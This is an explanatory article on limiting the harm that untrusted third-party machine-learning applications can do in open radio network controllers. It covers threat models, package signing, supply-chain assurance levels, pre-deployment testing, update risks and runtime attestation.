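# Containing untrusted AI components in open radio network controllers

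## Where outside applications plug into a radio network controller

A radio access network (RAN) is the part of a mobile network that connects phones and other devices by radio to the operator's core network. It consists of base stations and their software. The software divides up the spectrum, sets the antennas' transmit power, and hands a moving phone over from one cell (the area that one base station radio covers) to the next. In an open RAN, the operator can also install outside companies' programs, which read the base stations' measurements and change their settings while the network runs. Many of these programs use machine learning. Containing them means limiting what each one can read and change, so that a bad program does only limited harm to the network.

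### Why operators opened the base station

*Understanding O-RAN* (Polese, Bonati and colleagues, 2022) describes traditional base stations as all-in-one units from a handful of vendors, which operators have to treat as black boxes. An operator cannot tune such a unit closely to local traffic, or easily coordinate it with its neighbours or combine it with another vendor's equipment, so the first purchase tends to decide the later ones. In 2018 two industry groups that wanted to change this combined to form the O-RAN Alliance, which publishes specifications for O-RAN, an open architecture with standard interfaces between parts from different suppliers. AT&T's *Innovation & Responsible Technology* gives similar reasons from the buyer's side, citing a wider choice of vendors and a network that the operator can program.

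O-RAN splits the base station into three units. The radio unit sits near the antenna, where it transmits and receives radio signals and does the last steps of signal processing. The distributed unit does the rest of the time-critical processing, including scheduling transmissions. The central unit does slower jobs, such as managing each phone's connection and encrypting its traffic. The distributed and central units can run as software on ordinary servers.

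Above these units, O-RAN adds two RAN Intelligent Controllers (RICs), software platforms that host control applications and steer base stations. The near-real-time controller acts within 10 milliseconds to 1 second and hosts applications called xApps. It usually serves several base stations, so an xApp's decisions can affect hundreds or thousands of phones. The non-real-time controller acts on timescales above 1 second and hosts applications called rApps. It sits inside the operator's management system, which oversees the whole radio network.

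Researchers have proposed a third kind, the dApp, which would run inside the base station software itself. Some radio data are too bulky or too private to send to a distant controller, or would arrive too late to be of use. Mayhoub, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Telemetry to Intelligence*, compare the three kinds along these lines:

| Control application | Where it runs | Timescale | Main data |
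|---|---|---|---|
| rApp | Non-real-time controller | Above 1 second | Network-wide measurements, history, management data |
| xApp | Near-real-time controller | 10 milliseconds to 1 second | Recent base station measurements, policies from above |
| dApp (proposed) | Distributed or central unit | Below 10 milliseconds | Radio signals and other local data |

An operator might buy two applications from different companies. The first saves energy by switching cells off when few people are using them, since radio components account for most of a cellular network's power consumption. The second manages handovers, moving phones between cells to improve their connections or even out the load. The two applications affect each other because the phones in a cell that is about to be switched off have to move to other cells.

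### A measurement goes up and a command comes back

If the handover application is an xApp, it reaches the base stations through an interface called E2, which links the near-real-time controller to the distributed and central units. When a unit first connects, it sends the controller a list of the measurements it can report and the settings it lets the controller change. The xApp then subscribes to the measurements it needs, such as the strength of the signals that phones receive from nearby cells, and specifies either a reporting interval or an event that should trigger a report.

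From then on, the base station sends reports over E2. At the controller, the E2 terminator translates each report into the controller's internal message format, and the message router delivers it to the xApp. The xApp determines that a phone would get better service in a neighboring cell and sends back a control request identifying the phone and the target cell. The base station carries out the handover and returns an acknowledgement if the xApp requested one. If it can't carry out the handover, it returns a failure message with the reason.

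The base station can also start this exchange. In an example from Polese and colleagues, a phone begins to receive a neighbouring cell more strongly than its own by a preset margin. The base station suspends its normal handover procedure, notifies the xApp and starts a timer. The xApp can refuse the handover, or approve it and choose the target cell. If no reply arrives in time, for instance because the xApp has crashed or stalled, the base station either continues on its own or halts the procedure, depending on how the operator and vendor have configured it.

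In *xDevSM*, Feraudo, Maxenti and colleagues (2026) timed how long it took to receive an acknowledgement of control requests that capped the share of radio capacity available to one class of traffic. The average was 4.5 milliseconds with one open-source base station program and 7 milliseconds with another. These averages come from only two control exchanges, but they are well within the controller's one-second limit and too short for a person to approve each command. An acknowledgement also doesn't guarantee that a command took effect. For a different type of command, one of the two programs accepted and acknowledged the requests without applying them to the radio.

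### A policy comes down from the slower loop

An rApp normally interacts with the network indirectly, through R1, the interface between rApps and their platform. Over R1 it can obtain measurements that the management system has collected from the base stations over O1, the interface for management data. *Mapping the rApp Attack Surface* (Riggio, 2026) describes a typical case in which an rApp takes in performance figures for each cell, uses a machine-learning model to predict congestion, and generates a policy that shifts load to other frequency bands before the congestion occurs.

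The policy goes over R1 to the non-real-time controller, then over the A1 interface to the near-real-time controller. It is a short structured document containing an identifier, the phones, cells or types of traffic it covers, and one or more conditions or goals, such as a target for service quality or a preference among cells. In the near-real-time controller, the A1 mediator passes the policy to the xApps that accept policies of that type, and they work out which individual commands will satisfy it.

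Suppose the energy-saving application is an rApp. It forecasts low overnight traffic in one district and issues a policy that favours neighbouring cells over the one it plans to switch off. The handover xApp moves phones out accordingly, one command at a time over E2. Once the cell is nearly empty, the rApp switches it off through the management system's configuration service. The rApp's control loop may run for minutes or longer, but throughout that time its policy shapes decisions that the xApp makes in fractions of a second. According to Polese and colleagues, the feedback over A1 shows only whether the policy is in force, so the rApp has to infer the policy's effect from later measurements.

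A supplier could also write the energy saver as an xApp. xApps and rApps differ mostly in speed and breadth, and rApps can perform many of the same control functions over longer periods and larger areas.

### What the applications share, and how long they live

Most published research uses one open-source controller, which the O-RAN Alliance and the Linux Foundation develop together. *Managing O-RAN Networks* (Santos, Huff and colleagues, 2024) describes it from an xApp developer's point of view. Each xApp runs in one or more containers, which package a program with the libraries it needs. The xApps have separate containers but depend on shared services, two of which are important for containment.

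One connection point is the shared data layer, the database through which xApps read and write network data. It holds records of the connected base stations and the phones they serve. The phone records let an xApp recognise a phone as it moves between base stations. The handover application could hardly work without this, but such records could also expose a user.

The other is the message router, which carries reports, commands and policies around the controller. An xApp publishes a message of a certain type, and the router delivers it to every component registered for that type, so the xApp does not need their network addresses. This makes new applications easy to add, and means the registrations largely determine which components receive each message.

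The registrations come from the application's descriptor, a configuration file that the supplier delivers with the program. The descriptor lists the application's name, version and download location, the network ports to open, the message types the application will send and receive, and the policies it will accept. The supplier can also choose to include a limit on processor time and memory. Before installation, the controller compares the descriptor with a schema, a second file that specifies which entries must be present and in what format. The supplier also writes the schema for any custom settings. The comparison catches missing or malformed entries, but it would not catch an energy-saving application that registers for messages about individual phones for no good reason, because the request is correctly formatted.

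Riggio divides an application's life into four stages, and although that account concerns rApps, xApps go through much the same sequence:

- **Onboarding** covers the checks and registration by which the operator admits the application to the controller.
- **Instantiation** starts the program and connects it to the services it needs.
- **Operation** is the working life, in which the application takes in data and produces policies or commands.
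- **Termination** shuts the program down and frees its resources. On the open-source controller this also ends the xApp's subscriptions and removes its message routes.

To update an application, the operator onboards it again with the new descriptor, and the controller removes the running version and installs the new one. However, an administrator can change an xApp's optional settings while it is running.

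### What makes an application untrusted

The design is deliberately open to outside suppliers. Riggio compares the rApp model to a mobile phone's app store, where the operator owns the platform and third parties publish software that runs on it with access to sensitive resources. Calling an application untrusted means that the operator's safety should not depend on the application behaving well, not that its supplier is suspect. An application might misbehave in several quite different ways.

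The supplier of the energy saver might be malicious and have built it to degrade service or collect data. Or the supplier might be honest but the program compromised by an intruder who tampered with it on the supplier's build system. Even without an attacker, the program might be over-privileged, meaning that it does its job properly but has permission to read phone records when cell-level traffic figures would be enough. Riggio argues that behavioural monitoring cannot reliably detect this last case, because every access the program makes is authorised.

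An unaltered application from a reputable company, with the right permissions, can still make mistakes, such as forecasting a quiet night on the evening of a stadium concert. Such mistakes should be expected from software with so little exposure to real networks. Santos and colleagues reviewed 15 third-party xApps from the research literature and found that four existed only as theory, four had run in simulation and seven in emulated networks. An xApp's behavior can also vary with the base station software. Feraudo and colleagues ran one xApp, enforcing the same throughput limit, on two base station programs over the same radio hardware. It settled on a cap of 35% of radio capacity with one program and 40% with the other. That difference is harmless, but it came from software that the xApp's developer does not control.

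### How far deployment has gone

Third-party applications have only recently reached live commercial networks, and the public record is mostly about rApps. AT&T (2025) announced that in July 2025, after extensive testing, it became the first operator in the world to let a third-party rApp optimise its production network. The application ran on Ericsson's automation platform, and Sbeglia Nin (2025) reported in *AT&T deploys third-party rApp on live network using Ericsson AI platform* that it connected to the platform over R1. According to Ericsson's *AT&T deploys first third-party rApp on live production network*, the company's directory held more than 60 rApps at the time, but a directory entry does not show whether an operator runs the application.

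Figures for open RAN as a whole also need careful reading. AT&T (2026) reported in March that more than half of its traffic ran on "open-capable" hardware, which it defines as infrastructure designed to support open architectures over time. Such hardware could still come from a single vendor and run no outside software. Even the O-RAN Alliance, which has an interest in good news, reports in *Multiple operators are "getting their hands dirty" deploying O-RAN-based networks!* (2026) that large deployments are under way but that operators often begin with a few vendors and many find the work takes longer than expected. Blackman (2026), in *Tuesday (telco diary)*, sees the emphasis moving from supplier diversity towards standard interfaces as operators weigh the cost and complexity of integration.

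Operators nevertheless expect to use rApps more. *How rApps are accelerating the journey to autonomous RAN operations* (Van der Lande, Nichiforov and Lam, 2026) reports a January survey of 50 large operators, commissioned by Ericsson. The operators expected the amount of automation delivered through rApps to more than triple within two years. Many still relied on their established vendors to develop rApps, but they expected a large shift towards a mix of third-party and in-house applications. One North American engineering lead described a system that already runs around the clock and tilts the antennas of neighbouring cells to cover the gap when a site fails. "We just let it run," the lead said. In November, RCR Wireless News' *SMO/RIC-based RAN automation gains momentum (Reader Forum)* (2026) carried a market-research firm's projection that spending on these platforms and their applications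 would grow by 40% a year through 2030.

In *O-RAN specifications have matured significantly*, published after its 2026 summit, the O-RAN Alliance still listed the controllers' interfaces to third-party applications among the specifications it had to complete.

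## Deciding which threats to plan for

An operator can't guard equally well against every way an outside application might misbehave, so it usually sets priorities with a threat model. This lists what needs protecting and what could go wrong, then rates each threat by how likely it is and how much harm it would do. The main public threat model for O-RAN comes from WG11, the O-RAN Alliance's security working group.

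### How WG11 builds its catalogue

WG11 starts with assets, the equipment, software, interfaces and data worth protecting. It then looks for vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses someone could exploit, and for threats. The O-RAN Alliance's *O-RAN Security Threat Modeling and Risk Assessment* (2025) defines threats broadly as circumstances or events that could cause harm through an information system. In the shared data layer, for example, the records of connected phones are an asset, a missing check on who may read them is a vulnerability, and an xApp that uses them to track a subscriber's movements is a threat.

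Each threat has an identifier. One table links the threats to the vulnerabilities and assets involved, and another links them to 17 security principles, such as access control, secure updates and robust isolation. The catalogue is meant to show what binding requirements should cover, but WG11 puts the requirements themselves in a separate specification.

The last step is the risk rating, which combines severity with likelihood. The Quad Critical and Emerging Technology Working Group's *Open RAN Security Report* (2023), a product of the diplomatic partnership between Australia, India, Japan and the United States, describes how WG11 did this in its 2022 edition. Severity depended on five factors:

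- the effect on subscribers' privacy
- the effect on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the system
- the number of radio and distributed units affected
- the effect on the clocks that keep the units synchronised
- whether O-RAN specifications already contained requirements and controls against the threat

Likelihood depended on the skills and entry points an attacker would need, the number of exposed interfaces and, again, existing controls. It also depended on how closely the network followed a zero trust approach, in which defenders trust no component merely because of its location or owner and assume that an attacker may already be inside.

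The Quad working group objected to counting existing controls when rating risks. A control can make an attack less likely, but it doesn't make a successful attack less harmful. A risk assessment is also supposed to help decide which controls are necessary, which is difficult if the ratings already account for them.

WG11 has since changed the method. Version 9 of the threat model explicitly captures residual risk, the risk that remains after accounting for the applicable security requirements (O-RAN Alliance, *59 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since March 2026*, 2026). WG11 had earlier planned to revise the initial risk analysis during the year because the specifications now contain more protections (O-RAN Alliance, 2026).

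Residual risk ratings are useful, but a required control reduces risk only if the supplier implements it and the operator turns it on. The Quad working group points out that operators sometimes leave optional security features off because the features slow the network down or seem to address only a minor risk. An operator should therefore check which controls its network has before relying on a low residual rating.

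### The edition matters

Version 9, from July 2026, is much newer than the edition many readers will find first, *O-RAN Security Threat Modeling and Risk Assessment* (TR 104 106 V3.0.0). The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) published that edition in June 2025, but it reprints WG11's version 3.

The ETSI edition already has entries on xApps, rApps and the application life cycle. It differs most visibly from WG11's version 5 in its coverage of machine learning threats, which take up about one page in the ETSI edition and about nine in version 5. The O-RAN Alliance's *71 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since November 2025* describes further additions in version 8, including evasion attacks, in which someone feeds a trained model inputs chosen to make it give wrong outputs. WG11 also linked the existing AI threats to specific vulnerabilities.

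Version 9 refined the links between some AI threats and the assets they endanger. The threats it added mostly concern other parts of the network, such as timing signals and security configuration. An operator that writes the ETSI edition into a purchasing contract would get a reasonable list of the ways an application can misbehave, but few of the ways its model can be misled.

### What the catalogue contains on applications

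The Quad working group did its own risk assessment using WG11's 2022 catalogue. It removed 40 threats it considered duplicates, which left 82. It then sorted these with STRIDE, a Microsoft framework named after six kinds of threat: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying having done something), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining unauthorised rights).

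The table shows the main entries on applications and what happened to each. "Merged" means the group treated the entry as part of a broader one.

| WG11 entry | What could happen | Quad working group's rating |
|---|---|---|
| T-NEAR-RT-01 | An xApp tracks a subscriber's location or changes the subscriber's priority | Merged into T-NEAR-RT-02 |
| T-NEAR-RT-02 | The operator deploys a malicious xApp | Medium |
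| T-NEAR-RT-03 | An attacker exploits weak or missing identity checks on the near-real-time controller's services | Merged into a general entry on authentication and authorisation |
| T-NEAR-RT-04 | An attacker uses services on that controller without the right to do so | Merged into the same general entry |
| T-xApp-03 | An xApp breaks the isolation around it | Merged into a general entry on escaping from a container |
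| T-xApp-04 | False or malicious policies from the non-real-time controller influence xApps | Merged into a general entry on poor configuration |
| T-NONRTRIC-02 | Someone tracks subscribers through the non-real-time controller | High |
| T-rApp-05 | An rApp is malicious | High |
| T-rApp-07 | An rApp exploits the platform's services | Merged into T-rApp-05 |

Some of these threats depend on a flaw in the controller. Proper identity checks, for example, would mostly prevent T-NEAR-RT-03. T-NEAR-RT-01 is harder to prevent because a handover xApp needs the same phone records that a malicious xApp could misuse. The operator can't simply remove the records, so it has to limit which applications can read them and what those applications do with them.

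The ratings for tracking also look odd. Tracking a subscriber through the non-real-time controller is rated high risk, while tracking one with an xApp falls under an entry rated medium, even though the effect on the subscriber might be much the same. The ratings differ because the Quad working group scored components rather than individual threats. In its list of risks unique to open RAN, every threat to an rApp is high and every threat to an xApp is medium, whether the threat is spying, poisoned training data or a conflict between two applications. An operator can use the ratings to decide which component to worry about, but not which of an xApp's possible faults to deal with first.

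### Harm through permitted channels

Riggio argues that STRIDE misses an important class of threat. STRIDE works well for questions about interfaces, such as whether an intruder could alter a policy on its way from one controller to the other. But an approved rApp could issue a correctly formatted policy that quietly gives some customers worse service. The rApp would not have impersonated anyone or gained new rights, and the platform would have delivered the policy correctly.

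To cover such cases, Riggio describes five adversaries. Three are already familiar: the malicious supplier, the compromised build system and the over-privileged application. The other two break in from outside the application, one through the environment that runs the containers and the other through the operator's administrative systems.

These threats are worth separating because they call for different defences. Riggio matches supply-chain checks and behavioural monitoring to the malicious supplier and the compromised build system, and narrower permissions to the over-privileged application. Container isolation addresses break-ins from the execution environment, while strict authentication and authorisation of every request addresses break-ins through administrative systems. Isolation alone would do little about a malicious supplier, whose program can stay inside its container and misuse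 the permissions it already has.

Riggio also identifies four threat vectors, or routes by which harm could reach the network:

- **Supply chain and onboarding:** the operator admits a program that already contains malicious code.
- **Policy manipulation:** an rApp sends harmful policies over A1.
- **Data exfiltration:** an rApp, or someone controlling it, copies sensitive measurements out of the management system.
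- **Lateral movement:** an attacker goes from one compromised rApp to other rApps or to the platform.

Two invented scenarios show how these could combine. In the first, an rApp with a compromised build has permission to issue policies. Over several weeks it gives business customers less capacity, and the operator blames seasonal demand. Riggio recommends comparing each rApp's policies with its own earlier ones.

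In the second scenario, an operator runs twelve rApps from eight vendors. To save time during the rollout, it lets an energy-saving rApp read handover records from the entire network. An outside attacker later takes over the rApp and gains that access. The proposed fix is to narrow the rApp's permissions and isolate it properly from the other rApps.

Neither scenario describes a real incident, so they show that the routes are conceivable but give little evidence of how often anyone would use them. Riggio found no published vulnerabilities specific to rApps for policy manipulation or data exfiltration, and attributes this to a lack of research, since researchers have paid more attention to the near-real-time controller. That may well be right, but if few people have looked, the likelihood is unknown, and rating it high would be as much of a guess as rating it low.

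The criticism of WG11 is only partly fair. The Quad working group describes the 2022 catalogue as based on ISO 27005, a general standard for managing security risks. The group itself applied STRIDE to the catalogue afterwards. According to the O-RAN Alliance, WG11 does use STRIDE in a separate study of the management system, where rApps run. The 2022 catalogue also has entries for malicious rApps and false policies, which are very close to the threats Riggio has in mind.

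However, such a threat can get lost. When the Quad working group removed duplicates, it merged the false-policy entry, T-xApp-04, into one about poorly configured components. That makes a deliberately misleading policy look like a setup mistake, and an operator reading the shorter list might respond by checking its settings, where it would find nothing wrong.

The Quad working group assigned no threats to the repudiation category because it considered this a legal concept with limited relevance to network security. But in the first scenario, the operator's main difficulty is working out which application caused the slowdown. Reliable records of which application issued which policy would help, and they are a standard defence against repudiation.

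An over-privileged application is harder to include in a threat catalogue, because nothing has gone wrong yet. The O-RAN Alliance defines a threat in terms of unauthorised access, destruction, disclosure or modification of information, and denial of service. An energy-saving application that reads phone records with permission has done none of these. To find the problem, the operator has to compare what each application may read with what its job requires.

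### The dispute over severity

Riggio also objects that the Quad working group gives the non-real-time controller and its rApps only a medium severity rating. That is true of one input to the calculation, but the final risk rating for rApps is high. The Quad working group combined four inputs:

| Input | xApp | rApp |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on a single subscriber's session | Medium | Medium |
| Effect across the network | Medium | High |
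| Exposure to attackers | Medium | Low |
| Value to attackers | Medium | High |
| **Overall risk** | **Medium** | **High** |

The first two inputs give the impact, the next two give the likelihood, and the overall risk combines impact with likelihood. Riggio's complaint concerns the first row, but changing it from medium to high would not change either overall rating under the Quad working group's rules. This is because the effect across the network carries more weight, and it already puts rApps in the top category.

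So there is less disagreement about the rating than it appears. The reasoning behind the first row still matters, because an operator might rely on it when deciding how thoroughly to check an application. The Quad working group chose a medium rating because the controllers and their applications mainly optimise the network. If one failed or an attacker compromised it, service might get worse, but the group did not expect critical effects such as dropped sessions.

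This seems too optimistic for the handover and energy-saving applications. A bad enough decision by either would probably disconnect some subscribers. Elsewhere in the same report, the Quad working group rates the potential impact of a compromised or malicious application as "medium to high", because the O-RAN specifications don't clearly define what these applications do.

Riggio gives two reasons for a higher rating. The first is that the harm could outlast the attack. If a malicious rApp distorts the network results that the non-real-time controller uses to train a model, the model might learn poor settings and keep using them after the operator removes the bad policy. This could happen in principle, but the paper's experiment on policies did not test whether a model would learn poor settings or how much service would suffer. It measured how easily a monitor could detect the manipulation.

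The second reason is privacy. In another experiment, on an emulated network, an rApp with broad permissions gathered enough data in less than a day to reconstruct a movement pattern. The pattern showed handover success rates by cell and hour, which is less revealing than an identifiable person's route. Riggio's point about the rating scale is still a good one, because an application could reveal where someone goes every day without interrupting a call, and a scale based on the subscriber's session would tend to underrate that harm.

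The Quad working group treated privacy as part of the security of any component that handles personal data, and recommended a separate privacy assessment for each use of the network. It also summarised a 2022 study by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security that instead made privacy one of five protection goals and assessed the risks separately for users, operators, and the state and society. The German study rated only likelihood, not how severe a leak would be, but it does separate a subscriber's loss of privacy from an operator's loss of service.

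A bigger problem with the Quad working group's method is the exposure row, which depends on how many copies of a component a network has and how easily someone could reach them. Those criteria make sense for a radio unit on a street pole, but much less for an outside company's software, because the operator itself installs that software behind its own defenses.

If exposure for xApps were rated high instead of medium, the Quad working group's rules would raise their overall risk to high. The effect across the network might also be larger than the table shows. An operator could install the same xApp on many near-real-time controllers, and one bad update would then reach all of them. The medium rating is therefore a poor reason to check xApps less carefully than rApps.

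### What a threat model can and cannot show

A threat model is most reliable for finding gaps, since a threat with no control against it is a problem whether it is rated medium or high. The Quad working group compared WG11's principles, requirements and controls and found that some principles had no matching requirements, some requirements had no matching controls, and some components and interfaces had no specified controls. WG11 has since added many controls, but an operator can still run the same comparison on its own network.

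The totals are much less informative. The Quad working group split its 82 threats by component and STRIDE category into 1,338, of which only 55, or 4%, were unique to open RAN. That percentage is a poor measure of the new risk because it depends on how finely the other threats are divided. Two-thirds of the 55 received a high rating, compared with 46% of the full list. Five of the ten components and interfaces with the most high-rated threats were also unique to open RAN, including rApps and the R1, A1 and E2 interfaces.

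Other counts vary just as much. In the Quad working group's list, 27% of threats involved denial of service. *Attacking O-RAN Interfaces* cites a figure of 60% as of 2024 for risks related to denial of service and degraded performance. The two counts use different risk categories, so they don't necessarily conflict, but neither is a sound basis for dividing up a security budget.

The Quad working group also acknowledged that its ratings were partly subjective, since it did not have enough data for a quantitative assessment. It assumed a public network with basic security measures, so a network without them could face higher risks. Its laboratory tests covered only the connection between radio units and distributed units, and it left tests of the intelligent controllers and their applications for later. Its ratings for xApps and rApps therefore rest on reasoning about the design. Only tests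 on running systems can show that an attack works, and researchers have since found flaws in real controller code.

A list of threats leaves open who will deal with them. *Threat Modeling for O-RAN Cyber Risk, Governance, and Accountability* argues that networks with several vendors need clearly defined responsibility for protecting each asset. Riggio points out that after an incident, the operator could say that it followed the specifications, the platform vendor could say that its platform worked as specified, and the application's developer could say that the operator ran it in an unsuitable environment. The Quad working group holds the operator ultimately accountable, even where suppliers implement the controls. Before installing anything, the operator therefore has good reason to agree with its suppliers on who will handle each threat.

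## Vetting an application and checking that it stays the same

Suppliers and operators divide much of this work at onboarding. Before admitting a package, and again before each update, the operator needs to know who built it, whether anyone has altered it, what it contains, which permissions it requests and how it behaves in a test.

### Who built the package

To sign a package, the supplier computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character, and signs the hash with a private key that only the supplier should hold. The operator recomputes the hash and checks the signature using the supplier's certificate, which contains the matching public key. If everything matches, the package was signed by someone with the supplier's key, and nobody has changed it since.

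The certificate usually arrives in the same package, and an impostor could enclose a different one, so the operator checks that an authority it already trusts issued the certificate. ETSI's *O-RAN Security Requirements and Controls Specifications* (2025), which republishes WG11's requirements, has the operator install that authority's root certificate beforehand, through a separate trusted channel. After checking the supplier's signature, the operator adds its own, and the platform verifies both when it starts the application. The operator's signature matters because a supplier may sign packages that this operator never approved.

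### Which checks are mandatory

Published papers disagree about whether operators can rely on app packages being signed. Riggio writes that rApp packages don't have to be signed. *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) lists signed packages among the existing controls on both xApps and rApps.

On this point Gajjar and colleagues are right. ETSI applies one set of package rules to xApps and rApps alike, and uses "shall", the standard term for a mandatory requirement, for each of these steps:

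- The supplier certifies and signs the package before delivery.
- The operator's management system verifies the signature on arrival.
- The operator tests the package for known vulnerabilities and reports any it finds.
- The supplier fixes them.

In its annual security update, the O-RAN Alliance (2025) also listed signing by the vendor and validation by the management system as mandatory. *rApp/xApp Attestation* (Alimohammadi, Şahin and colleagues, 2026) reports that WG11's 2026 test specification still covers package signing and verification.

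Some of the confusion may come from the fact that certificates have two uses here. Gajjar and colleagues also cite a rule that gives each running xApp a certificate of its own. When an xApp registers, the near-real-time controller assigns it an identifier, and the operator's certificate authority issues a certificate containing that identifier. The controller can then recognise the xApp whenever it asks for data. This certificate identifies a running program, whereas the signing certificate identifies the company that supplied the package. (The control number that Gajjar and colleagues give for signed packages actually belongs to a rule on authenticating interfaces in ETSI's edition, which can't have helped.)

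Even a mandatory requirement binds a supplier only if a contract or regulation refers to the specification. The supplier also certifies its own package, using evidence such as vulnerability scans and penetration tests. In the *Open RAN Technical Priority Document*, five operators likewise gave high priority to certification by test suites, signing and validation for software on the cloud platform. In 2025 the O-RAN Alliance was preparing a security assurance programme that would evaluate O-RAN components against WG11's tests. This could give operators better evidence than the supplier's own certification.

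### What it contains and how it was made

A signature covers the finished package but doesn't identify the components inside it, so the operator also needs a software bill of materials, which lists them. ETSI requires one with every delivery, including patches. It must give each component's name, version, supplier and dependencies. If researchers later find a flaw in a software library, the operator can search these lists for applications that use the affected version.

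The bill of materials leaves out known vulnerabilities because that information would soon be out of date, so the operator has to keep checking the components against current vulnerability databases. ETSI requires only the top level of components, plus a second level for open-source software, so a flawed library further down might not appear. According to the specification, a bill of materials also offers no protection against unreported flaws, whether accidental or deliberate.

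The list's required fields can identify the software library that runs a machine-learning model for saving energy, but they leave out something more basic, the data from which the model learned. Katsis, Karim and Bertino (2025), in *Zero-Trust Strategies for O-RAN Cellular Networks*, criticise an earlier survey for overlooking benchmark datasets, training records and watermarks as ways to verify models that people can't easily inspect.

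Build provenance is a signed record of how a package was made, including the source code and the build system that produced it. An intruder who stole the supplier's key could put a valid signature on a program built somewhere else. Provenance could expose the substitution because the record would be missing or would name the wrong build system. ETSI's package rules don't require provenance.

### Four levels of assurance

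*Towards a Zero-Trust Supply-Chain Assurance Rubric for O-RAN RIC Applications* (Chiu, 2026) combines these kinds of evidence into four levels. An operator would choose the minimum level for each environment and reject applications that fall below it.

| Level | Development practices | Bill of materials | Signing and provenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Informal review only | Not required | Unsigned or impossible to verify |
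| 1 | Written development policy and basic review | List of components and a basic vulnerability scan | Signed package with version labels that nobody can reuse |
| 2 | Protected build and release systems | Also an approved list of components, with monitoring | Controlled build with verifiable provenance |
| 3 | Separation of duties and hardened build machines | Also a documented process for exceptions | Hardened build platform and protection against downgrades |

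An application's overall level is its lowest level in any column, so one with excellent provenance but no bill of materials is at level 0. A package that met only ETSI's mandatory rules would probably be around level 1, since it could lack provenance.

In one of Chiu's three walkthroughs, an attacker breaks into a supplier's release or distribution system and publishes an altered xApp under a legitimate version label. The operator requires level 2, so an automated checker compares the package's hash with the submitted record, the signer with a list of trusted signers, and the provenance with the approved source code and build system. If any of these doesn't match, the checker blocks the update. It can refer less clear cases, such as an unexpected component in the bill of materials, to a person.

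How well this works would depend on where the attacker got in. If someone swapped the file after the supplier signed it, the signature check alone would catch the change. If someone stole the signing key, provenance could catch it. But if the attacker changed the source code or took over the approved build system, every check might pass. This happened outside telecoms in the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020. Intruders inserted malicious code while the company was building its network management software, and the company then signed and distributed it as an ordinary update. Level 3 would make such a break-in harder but couldn't rule one out.

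Chiu describes the evaluation as analytical. It consists of the walkthroughs and a design for the checker, with no deployment data. Nobody has yet measured how often the checker would accept a bad package or reject a good one, how long it would take, or whether it would agree with human reviewers. The levels look useful as a purchasing checklist, but there is no evidence that operators who use them admit fewer bad applications.

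### What it asks for and how it behaves in a test

The next thing to check is the descriptor, where the supplier lists what the application needs. ETSI requires the descriptor to support security rules, including permissions and traffic filters, and the cloud platform to apply them.

Chiu's checker would compare the request with a profile the operator approved for that kind of application, to catch permissions that are correctly declared but unnecessary. An energy-saving application that asked for individual phone records would fail the check or go to a person for review. The check only works if the operator has decided in advance what an energy-saving application needs. The controller also has to enforce the approved permissions once the application is running.

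A test environment should show whether the program matches its description. In *The xApp Store*, Rodgers and Harvey (2025) built a prototype store that puts each xApp through such an environment before making it available to live controllers. The store first checks the xApp's manifest, a file similar to the descriptor, against a schema. It then installs the xApp on a test controller connected to a simulated 5G network and compares its behaviour with the manifest. If the xApp fails, the developer gets a report.

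The prototype also builds each xApp from its source code, which removes the need to trust a supplier's build system. That suits open-source xApps, but a commercial supplier might well refuse to share its code.

The test has a serious gap because the xApps could monitor the simulated network but not control it, as the available software didn't fully support control commands. The test could check whether a handover xApp reads signal measurements correctly, but not whether it moves phones between cells sensibly. Rodgers and Harvey also found that many existing xApps bypass the controller's normal message system to save time. They captured network traffic inside the test environment to observe this, but learned nothing useful. They tested on only one kind of controller because their xApps wouldn't readily run on others.

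A better simulator would fix some of this, but a short test can cover only a small part of the conditions an application will meet in a live network. Passing it is weak evidence of how the application will behave under the others.

### Updates and removal

An application might change after it has passed every check. The O-RAN Alliance's threat model has seven entries on the application life cycle, most of which concern changes after the first approval. The table pairs each entry with the closest rule in ETSI's specification.

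| Threat | What could happen | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|
| T-AppLCM-01 | An attacker in the management system alters an update before onboarding | Mandatory signature check on arrival |
| T-AppLCM-02 | An attacker in the cloud platform alters the program as it starts | Mandatory check of both signatures at start-up |
| T-AppLCM-03 | An attacker replaces the application with an older, vulnerable version | Protection recommended, not mandatory |
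| T-AppLCM-04 | An attacker exploits missing or badly written security settings in the descriptor | Descriptor must support security rules, but no set standard for how strict they are |
| T-AppLCM-05 | An attacker changes those settings | Mandatory signature on the package |
| T-AppLCM-06 | The operator removes an application badly and leaves its credentials valid | Mandatory revocation and a removal report |
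| T-AppLCM-07 | Keys or other secrets remain after removal | Secure deletion, under the cloud platform's storage rules |

The rule for T-AppLCM-01 is weaker than it looks because the attacker in this entry has already broken into the management system, which also checks the signature. If the attacker could also change the checking software or the trusted root certificate, the check would offer little protection.

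A signature check can't stop a downgrade to a version with a dangerous flaw that a later release fixed, because the supplier's signature on the old version is still genuine. ETSI requires updates to go through the same checks as new packages, but only recommends protection against downgrades. Its mandatory rules help indirectly, because they require the operator to keep vulnerable packages out of the catalogue from which it installs applications.

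An operator can't ban old versions outright, because if a new release of the handover xApp starts dropping calls, going back to the previous one may be the quickest way to restore service. Chiu suggests recording who authorised each rollback, which would let the operator make approved rollbacks while blocking unapproved downgrades.

ETSI requires operators to revoke a removed application's certificates, access tokens and identifiers, because someone else could use a leftover credential to connect as that application. It also recommends archiving the old software. Operators that do so should keep the archive separate from the installation catalogue, because someone could otherwise use it for a downgrade.

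### Checking the running program

All these checks examine a package in storage or at start-up. An intruder who later changed the program in the server's memory would leave the package and its signatures untouched. Attestation is meant to detect such changes by repeatedly checking that the running program is still the approved one.

Alimohammadi, Mayhoub and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework*, built a version for xApps. The near-real-time controller keeps a trusted copy of the xApp's code. At each check, it sends the xApp a fresh random number. A small function inside the xApp hashes this number together with the code in memory and returns the result. The controller does the same calculation on its own copy. If the results differ, the running code has changed or the trusted copy is out of date. The random number prevents a tampered xApp from replaying an old correct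 answer.

The researchers tested this on an open-source controller connected to an emulated radio network, with a check every five seconds. They assumed an attacker who could already write to the xApp's memory on the server. When they injected code there, attestation detected it every time, and the controller was set to block the altered xApp.

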